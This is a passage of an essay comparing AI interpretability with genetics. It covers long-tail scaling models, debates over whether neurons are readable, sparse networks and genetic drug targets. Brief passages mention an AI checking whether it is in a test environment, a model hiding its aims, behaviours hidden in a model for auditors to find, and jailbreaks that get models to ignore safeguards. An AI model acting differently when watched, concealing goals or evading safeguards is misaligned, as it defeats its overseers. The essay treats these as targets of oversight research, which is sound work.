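Park offered two precedents. The discouraging one was the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, which many neuroscientists opposed as premature. The more hopeful one was gene editing, where "immense trial and error" has given scientists some ability to predict effects from DNA alone. Still, he expected even the best-understood edits to have unforeseen side effects.

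Several readers replied that safety doesn't require detailed predictions. One pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Another, who had worked in neuroscience, suggested that researchers might only need to understand the parts of an AI that plan and assign value, and could ignore how it represents ordinary objects such as chairs. Park agreed that rough predictions were possible, but he doubted that researchers could extract them quickly or trust them in unfamiliar environments.

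Another reply was that irreducibility turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Chemists predict new situations fairly well and ecologists badly, although neither can follow every molecule. This seems right, so the useful question is how much more researchers can explain for each extra part they understand.

### How fast the unexplained remainder shrinks

A simple model gives an exact answer. Rank the parts of a network from most to least important, and suppose that the k-th part contributes in proportion to k^−(1+α), where α is a positive number. Once researchers have explained the first K parts, the remainder is the sum of all the later contributions. For large K, the area under a smooth curve is a good approximation to that sum:

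R(K) = Σ k^−(1+α) over all k > K ≈ ∫ x^−(1+α) dx from K to ∞ = K^−α / α

To halve the remainder, researchers must multiply the number of explained parts by some factor m:

(mK)^−α = ½ K^−α, so m = 2^(1/α)

The smaller α is, the more of the total lies in the long tail of minor parts, and the factor rises very steeply.

| α | Increase in parts needed to halve the remainder | Parts needed to explain 50% | Parts needed to explain 90% |
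|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 | About 60 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | About 580 | About 5.7 billion |

When α is 0.1, a team has to explain 580 parts to cover half of what the network does, and about 594,000 to cover three-quarters. Reaching half might therefore look like excellent progress even though far more work remains.

These totals assume that the list never ends, which makes them too high for a real network. If the list stops after a million parts, then with α = 0.1 researchers need about 62,000 of them to explain 90%. If it stops after a billion, they need about 3.9 million. That is far fewer than 5.7 billion, though still a great deal of work.

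### Skills ranked by how often a model uses them

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give a reason to expect a list like this inside language models. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). As models grow, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the curve averages over many small jumps. In their account, a model learns separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, starting with those it can use most often. The k-th quantum helps on a fraction of tokens given by

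p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

where ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over the whole list, so that the fractions add up to 1. If every missing quantum adds the same loss wherever the model needs it, a model that has learned n quanta has an avoidable loss proportional to n^−α. This is the same sum as before, except that it counts what the model has yet to learn instead of what researchers have yet to explain. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, then n grows in step with the size of the model, and researchers can estimate α from the scaling law.

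For interpretability, the list would end at the last quantum the model has learned. Each larger model would have a longer list, so explaining the same number of quanta would cover a smaller share of what that model does.

Michaud and colleagues first checked that the mechanism can work, using an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network must determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones include an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed the formula with α = 0.4. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly at close to the predicted rate.

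The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, loss fell with size at a rate that implies α = 0.083, so halving the remainder would take about 4,200 times as many parts. Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which training would change the weights in similar ways, assuming that similar changes indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups implied α = 0.24, in which case halving the remainder would take only about 18 times as many parts.

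They put the uncertainty in this second estimate at 0.2 or more, so α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the remainder takes over 30 million times as many parts if α is 0.04, but only about 5 times as many if it is 0.44. So the groups are compatible with a long tail but don't establish how long it is.

Michaud and colleagues borrowed two terms from genetics. They called a prediction "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and "polygenic" if it depends on many. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of only one, which suggests that most predictions are polygenic. But the same pattern would appear if models learned gradually and had no discrete quanta, and Michaud and colleagues thought discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption.

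They nevertheless saw the model as good news for interpretability. If the model is right, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta", which researchers could perhaps then translate into something like computer code. A complete list is a much clearer goal than most explanations of neural networks offer. Whether anyone could finish the list depends on α and on where the list ends.

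### What later work has found

The biggest problem for this argument is that a smooth scaling law need not come from a long list of skills. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small networks, built like language models, to predict random walks between about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links. They generated the links at random, so neither the points nor the links followed a power law, the kind of formula that gives the list of quanta its long tail. The loss still followed a power law as the networks grew.

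The estimate of α also depends on how researchers fit the curve. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the loss that no model could avoid can make an exponent appear less than half its true size. If Pythia's true α were 0.166 rather than 0.083, halving the remainder would take about 65 times as many parts, not 4,200 times as many.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how fast loss falls with more data, without assuming any list of skills. Their formula uses how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. It has no adjustable parameters and closely matched the results for models trained on two collections of text.

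Other work still supports a long tail. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the fact that a few words are very common and many are rare. With some further assumptions, it derives scaling laws from the way new words and new information keep appearing as a text gets longer. This suggests that there will always be more rare material to learn, but it doesn't suggest that a network stores that material as separate parts.

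Researchers have also found that the original quantization model needs changes. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, repeating the text when it ran out. A shortage of text hurt larger models more. They wrote a new formula, motivated by the same idea of learning separate skills, in which model size and the amount of text interact, and it fitted their results better than the original. Others still use the basic idea as a working assumption. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why a more expressive network design should make better use of training.

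### When the remainder would shrink faster

The formula assumes that researchers work through a fixed list of parts, explain them one at a time, and care about each in proportion to its average importance. Each assumption could be wrong.

A network's skills may share parts. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks on a hard task that combined four simpler ones. The combination was learned by 27 of 40 networks when the training data included the simpler tasks, and by none of the 40 when it didn't. The successful networks probably built the hard skill out of the easy ones. If so, researchers who had explained the easy skills would already have explained much of the hard one.

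Reuse like this could greatly reduce the work. Suppose that the ranked list describes behaviours, and that each behaviour combines two reusable parts. Explaining K parts could then account for about K² behaviours. If those were the most common ones, the remainder would fall as K^−2α. For α = 0.1, halving the remainder would take 32 times as many parts, compared with 1,024 times as many without reuse. With three parts per behaviour, it would take only about 10 times as many. This is a best case, because researchers would also have to understand how the parts combine.

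Sharing doesn't help if the list already consists of reusable parts. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) derive the same kind of tail for quanta that build on one another. In their account, a few general routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, support many specialised ones, such as fixing a particular kind of bug in a program. A long tail results if, for example, each level of specialisation has twice as many routines as the one above but gets 7% less use in total. It then takes ten levels to halve the remainder, and ten doublings multiply the number of routines by 1,024, which is the result for α = 0.1.

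Minniti and colleagues also recovered 13 candidate quanta from a small network that writes numbers as English words. The simpler model they built from these had 36% as many parameters and made the same top prediction as the original about 85% of the time. This is encouraging, but they have not yet tested the method on large language models, and people already know the short procedure for naming numbers.

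Explaining parts one at a time may also be impossible, which would make the formula too optimistic. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one family recoverable. With a little retraining, the networks could often still do some tasks from the other family, so the two were partly entangled. The degree of entanglement varied greatly between training runs. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) similarly objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent contributions that add up. If every pair of parts might interact, 580 parts would mean about 168,000 pairs to check.

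Average importance is a poor guide to safety. Explaining a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the share of behaviour explained, but a model that answers 100 million prompts a day would show it 10,000 times a day. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is strongest here. Researchers who want to rule out every dangerous behaviour can't stop after explaining 90% of a model's behaviour, or even 99.9%, because they don't know in advance which rare behaviours matter.

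Researchers who care about one known behaviour have a much easier task. If it depends on 200 parts, they need to explain only those 200, whether the whole network has a million parts or a billion. One reader of Park's post imagined finding the computation that an AI uses to check whether it is still in a test environment, then changing the result to see how the AI behaves. That would require understanding very little of the rest of the network. Another reader replied that a method that finds the kinds of danger people can already imagine may not find the others. Even a known behaviour may depend on many parts, since most of the individual predictions that Michaud and colleagues examined seemed to depend on several quanta.

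## The view that networks are easier to explain than genomes

Suppose a model does depend on a very long list of parts. How discouraging this is depends on how much work it takes to study each part and on whether understanding one part makes the next one easier to understand. Some researchers think networks are far better than genomes in both respects. Engineers can also change how they make networks, so later ones could be easier to explain.

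### Experiments that biologists cannot run

Interpretability researchers who have a model's weights can run almost any experiment on it, while geneticists mostly observe people without intervening.

| Experiment | On a network | In biology |
|---|---|---|
| Record every internal value | Possible on any input | Partly possible. Some methods measure thousands of genes in a single cell, but they usually destroy the cell |
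| Change one part exactly, then undo it | Possible for any weight or activation | Partly possible. Gene editing can change a single letter, but sometimes alters other places too and is hard to reverse |
| Repeat an input on identical copies | Possible, apart from small rounding differences | Only roughly possible. Identical twins and inbred mice share their DNA but not their histories |
| Replay the system's history | Possible if the developer kept the training data and saved copies | Possible for some microbes, but not for people |

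Biologists have come closest to replaying evolution with bacteria. Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* since 1988 and frozen samples every 500 generations. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The team restarted evolution from the frozen samples, and the ability reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, which suggested that an earlier mutation had made it more likely to evolve. This kind of experiment is routine for networks. The Pythia language models, for example, come with 154 saved copies of each model from throughout training, along with the exact order of the training text.

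The greatest advantage may be the ability to repeat an input. In the GWAS equation, y = μ + βx + ε, the other differences between people (ε) are usually much larger than the effect of one variant. With a network, a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one part the second time:

y₁ − y₀ = (μ + β + ε) − (μ + ε) = β

Everything else is the same in both runs, so ε cancels and a single pair gives the effect on that prompt. The effect will differ between prompts, so researchers still need many pairs to estimate its average. Take an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, like that of the variant in the first section, and suppose that it varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The GWAS threshold requires an estimate about 5.45 times its standard error, which takes

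(5.45 × 0.1 / 0.02)² ≈ 740

pairs of runs. The genetic study needed about 180,000 people.

So detecting tiny effects, which took geneticists the most effort, is a small problem for interpretability. But easier experiments don't reduce the number of parts to study. In the model of the long tail with α = 0.1, halving the unexplained remainder takes 1,024 times as many parts, so if each experiment took a thousandth of the effort, the same total effort would achieve only about one halving. Researchers also can't learn what a part means just by measuring its effect.

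Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He bet "strongly" that within 5–10 years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, a capability he compared to an MRI scan. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei encouraged neuroscientists to join the field, partly because data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from biological ones. He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

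Amodei did not think the field was close to a complete catalogue. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the catalogue covered at most about 3% of the model's concepts. His forecast depends on being able to diagnose a model's problems with much less than a full explanation, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what each cell is doing. He also worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to catch up, since systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

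### Neurons that researchers may have misread

Amodei recalls that when Anthropic began studying language models, most neurons looked like "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". The company attributed this to superposition, and progress stalled until researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks the field misdiagnosed the problem. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are readable and that researchers can study them directly.

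Cammarata began with a neuron in InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to both cats and cars. Researchers had studied such neurons by adjusting an artificial image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, by the Chinese technology journalist 高允毅 (2026), explains why this could mislead them. The network had been trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron was detecting. Cammarata kept the artificial images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what lowered the neuron's value. He found that the neuron responded to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels lowered its value.

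*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and presented this as evidence of superposition. Cammarata now thinks these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, as dogs and cars often do in photographs. If the network had been storing the car feature among the dog neurons, later neurons should have read that combination back out, but he found none that did. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

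Two reinterpreted examples would be weak evidence about a whole network, so Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. He kept its size and training data but added design improvements that engineers had later introduced to help deep layers learn. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original, but could interpret 99–100% of them in the retrained version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size.

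Neurons in the smallest versions of the network covered broader concepts, even though these versions should have been the hardest to read if networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room. One neuron might respond to cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. In the most extreme test that 高允毅 describes, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

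These results are consistent with the toy models of superposition, whose features were unrelated to one another. A network trained on photographs can also merge two kinds of car with little loss.

If Cammarata is right, this may be the best reason to expect interpretability to do better than genetics. Many of the rare items in a network's long tail would be refinements of common ones, so understanding the neuron for cars would make it easier to understand the neurons for particular models of car. Geneticists get much less help of this kind. In the omnigenic model, most of the genes that affect height have no special connection to growth, and knowing what one of them does reveals little about the others.

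### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron learns, it extends its response to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata worked this out by following neurons through training, which is possible only because researchers can replay it.

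He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, and the deep layers were still messy. When he followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too had spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. So his argument requires that the meanings sharing a neuron have some connection researchers can discover, not that every neuron has a single meaning.

The danger is that people are very good at finding connections after the fact. A fox's face and a jet of water share a V shape, but an imaginative researcher could probably link many pairs of images chosen at random. Knowing how "do it yourself" came to activate the "iy" neuron is also different from predicting that it would. Prediction matters more to a safety inspector, because a dangerous behaviour could be an offshoot that nobody has thought to look for.

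### What the 90% figure counts

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and the audit treated these two sides, or "poles", separately. It estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

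In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron all differed between that study and the one that reported 90%, so the two figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from any one change.

The number of jobs a neuron appears to have depends on how strong a response must be to count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds strongly to the ship and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one job if researchers ignore the weak responses and several related jobs if they count them. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage varies with such choices and says he included it partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number. He also found that tools can make neurons look messier than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently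 unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it checked only earlier words.

Other researchers had already questioned whether neurons deserved their bad reputation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as the features of an SAE do, and used neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone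 and Dunlap sampled.

### Testing whether the descriptions predict anything

A good description of a neuron should let someone predict when it will fire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts to use.

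To test how many neurons matter at any moment, they first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons therefore have most of their influence when they fire strongly, which is also when researchers can describe them best.

A loss increase of 2.9% is small but not negligible. As a rough guide, Pythia's loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, so a model with 2.9% more loss would be smaller by a factor of

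1.029^(1/0.083) ≈ 1.4

On that scale, removing the weak activations hurt performance about as much as making the model 30% smaller. The exponent comes from a different family of models, but the comparison suggests that the weak activations together contribute somewhat to performance, much like the many variants whose effects are too small for a GWAS to detect.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a description of each. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

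- A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations, token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that the test could repair.
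- A model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from passages where the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would identify 95 of the 100 firings but also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right. The real judge may do much better on ordinary text, but the 95% figure alone doesn't show that. The simulations and the newly written text are stronger evidence, because a vague description would be unlikely to reproduce most of a neuron's effect or make it fire more strongly than anything in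 a huge collection of text.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest. But they also found some that are genuinely polysemantic, so the title of Cammarata's essay overstates his colleagues' findings.

All of these tests depend on the texts that researchers choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt itself. It also suggests that any explanation should reveal more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. A neuron labelled "Colorado" that fires on a text about Colorado does not meet this standard.

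### A readable part is not an explained behaviour

The essay attracted a lot of attention, including from OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), a Newsroom America summary, gives several less favourable responses from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

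Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, because Cammarata counts the neurons that have a recognisable function, while Hilton estimates how much people understand about what the neurons do together. Someone could know 90% of the words in a language and still be unable to follow a legal contract written in it. Hilton's figure is a judgement, because there is no agreed way to measure the whole of a model's workings.

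Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

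In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) pruned 23 open models in much the same way as Tigges and colleagues had. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. The table shows the results for models that don't use experts.

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
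|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. On average, the number needed rose about 80% each time the total doubled. This supports the view that explanations will yield less and less, because bigger models use more parts at once, even if each part is easy to read.

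A set of neuron labels is far from an explanation. At ten words per neuron, describing the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take nearly three million words. Most of those neurons probably matter little to any one question, so explaining a single behaviour could take far fewer words. But researchers still have to find the neurons that matter and work out how they combine.

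The group also found that Goodfire's result looked somewhat better because Tigges and colleagues did not prune the "shared expert", a set of neurons that the model uses on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%, so the model is still fairly sparse. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire studied.

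Shone and Dunlap are more hopeful about explaining behaviours that depend on many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Most of the variants that affect height offer no such clue. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in a model.

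### Building networks that are easier to read

Geneticists have to explain the genome that evolution produced, but AI developers can choose a different design, as Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests. Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different design for small language models in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models. In an ordinary one, each neuron connects to thousands of others. During training, they forced almost all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had just a few connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

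The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They fixed every part outside the circuit at its average value, so those parts could no longer pass on information about the prompt. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

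The quotation mark circuit is small enough to describe in full. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects that the opening mark is a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. Much later in the network, one attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. The model then predicts a matching mark.

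Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a nested list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. This is the kind of result testingthewaters asks for, because the explanation revealed a weakness that was not obvious from the prompt.

Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100–1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same abilities. Making a model sparser generally made its circuits simpler but its predictions worse, although making the model larger could improve both. They had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the largest models have billions or trillions of weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain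 the ordinary model, but these results were preliminary.

Biologists tried something similar in 2016, when researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes by removing nearly every gene it could do without. They still did not know what 149 of the remaining genes did, so making a system small does not necessarily make it easy to understand. Gao and colleagues had the advantage of being able to limit the connections between parts, which is much harder in a living cell.

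Gao defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Nanda's team had just explained its move away from that goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Gao gave two main reasons to continue. The first is that different explanations can predict the same behaviour, particularly if a model is hiding its aims. He compared studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with mistaken assumptions. Seeing the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which can expose several of those assumptions at once.

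His second reason is that future AI systems may be very different from current ones. A method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning, but researchers who understand why a method works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail. Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress, because researchers can test whether a circuit does the task on its own and whether it is getting simpler.

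The second reason is strongest if new systems reuse mechanisms that researchers already understand. Cammarata's retrained networks offer some support for this, since they seemed to organise concepts in similar ways across a 300-fold range of sizes. Sparse models offer less support, because nobody has yet built one as capable as the best ordinary models. A complete explanation of how a small model closes a quotation mark may be the first of many, or it may be possible only because the task is so simple.

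## The view that usefulness matters more than full explanation

Gao defends complete understanding as a goal, while Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for it is misguided. A third group of researchers thinks this disagreement doesn't matter very much, because a partial explanation can be enough to treat a disease or catch a misbehaving model. They think people should judge research by the problems it solves. Several successful treatments came from genes that explain only a small part of the variation in a trait, which is good evidence for this view.

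### Treatments from genes that explain little

Most drugs that enter clinical trials never reach patients. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested whether a drug does better when genetic studies have already linked its target to the disease. They compared the chances of getting from the first phase of trials to approval:

P(approval, with genetic support) / P(approval, without it) = 2.6

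About 10% of all drug programmes succeed. If a programme without genetic support has a 9% chance of success, one with support has about a 23% chance, so roughly three in four programmes with genetic support still fail.

The ratio was higher when researchers were more confident about which gene a variant affects, but it barely changed with the size of the variant's effect, how common the variant is or the year of its discovery. Later discoveries tend to explain less of the variation in a trait, yet they were about as good at pointing to successful drugs. This is some of the best evidence that new discoveries can remain useful while the share of variation explained levels off. However, this evidence is about the value of each discovery, and later discoveries required much larger studies.

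A gene whose common variants have small effects can still be a good drug target, because a drug can change the gene's activity far more than those variants do. Statins block an enzyme made by the gene *HMGCR*. Common variants near this gene change LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, by only a few percent, but statins often lower it by 30–50%.

The gene *PCSK9* went from discovery to treatment in 12 years. In 2003, researchers studying French families found that rare mutations in it caused very high LDL. The gene's protein leads liver cells to destroy the receptors that remove LDL from the blood, and these mutations made it more active. Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues then looked for people with the opposite problem, a copy of the gene that worked poorly or not at all. Their 2006 study followed Americans for 15 years:

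| Participants | Carriers | LDL in carriers | Coronary heart disease in carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,363 Black participants | 2.6% had a copy that didn't work | 28% lower | 88% lower |
| 9,524 white participants | 3.2% had a copy with a milder change | 15% lower | 47% lower |

The formula from the first section, 2p(1 − p)β², roughly estimates how much these variants explain. Nearly every carrier has one copy, so the frequencies are about half the percentages in the table, or 1.3% and 1.6%. Average LDL was around 138 milligrams per decilitre, with a standard deviation of about 40, so the reductions were about 0.95 and 0.52 standard deviations.

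2 × 0.013 × 0.987 × 0.95² ≈ 0.023

2 × 0.016 × 0.984 × 0.52² ≈ 0.009

So the variants explained only about 2% of the variation in LDL in one group and 1% in the other. Yet they were enough to show that blocking the PCSK9 protein should lower LDL and prevent heart disease, and that people can live healthily with less of it. Regulators approved two antibodies against PCSK9 in 2015. In a trial with 27,564 patients, one of them lowered LDL by 59% and reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by 15% over about two years. The carriers in the 2006 study probably benefited more because their LDL had been low since birth.

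The role of *BCL11A* took more work to find. Sickle-cell disease comes from a mutation in the adult form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Babies start life with a fetal form that the mutation doesn't affect, and patients who keep making it have milder symptoms. In 2007 and 2008, genome-wide studies linked the amount of fetal haemoglobin in adults to variants in *BCL11A*. These variants explain about 5–15% of the variation, depending on the population, which is a lot for common variants but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

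Researchers then reduced the activity of *BCL11A* in developing red blood cells, and the cells made more fetal haemoglobin. Switching the gene off throughout the body would be dangerous because other cells need it. In 2013, a team found that the variants lie in an enhancer that controls the gene specifically in developing red blood cells. The gene-editing treatment Casgevy disrupts this enhancer in a patient's own blood stem cells. In its main sickle-cell trial, 29 of the 30 patients who were followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. British and American regulators approved the treatment in late 2023.

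Neither treatment required a full account of LDL or fetal haemoglobin. But Casgevy did require a detailed understanding of one gene in one type of cell, so its success supports studying one thing thoroughly rather than settling for a vague explanation. The two treatments are two of the best-known successes among thousands of genetic associations, most of which have not led to a treatment.

### What polygenic scores can decide

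A polygenic score uses many variants at once, so it usually explains more of the variation in a trait than any single gene does, but it is often less useful for deciding what to do about one patient. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) examined 926 published scores for 310 diseases. When the threshold for each score was set so that 5% of the people who stayed healthy would test positive, the typical score identified only 11% of those who developed the disease.

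A score can be strongly linked to a disease and still do this badly. Suppose the scores of people who get a disease follow the same bell curve as everyone else's, but shifted up by d standard deviations. At the same threshold, the share of cases that the score identifies is

1 − Φ(1.645 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If each standard deviation of the score multiplies the odds of disease by 1.6, which is typical of a good score for breast cancer, then d = ln 1.6 = 0.47 and the score identifies 12% of cases. To identify 80%, each standard deviation would have to multiply the odds by about 12.

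Scores are more useful when doctors combine them with other information to make a low-stakes decision. In the WISDOM trial, which reported its results in December 2025, about 28,000 American women had either yearly mammograms or a screening schedule based on their risk, which was estimated partly from a polygenic score. The risk-based schedule did no worse at preventing advanced cancers, but it did not reduce the number of biopsies. Doctors also have to check that a score works in the patient's population.

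### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar practical test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard safety problems, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler methods could not. The team chose to test them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task where they expected SAEs to have an advantage.

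Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. These prompts counted as harmful even if the model complied with the request. Others looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training and kept 3,850 for a harder test, which drew on different sources and included jailbreaks absent from training. A detector that had only learned to recognise the training prompts would do badly on this test.

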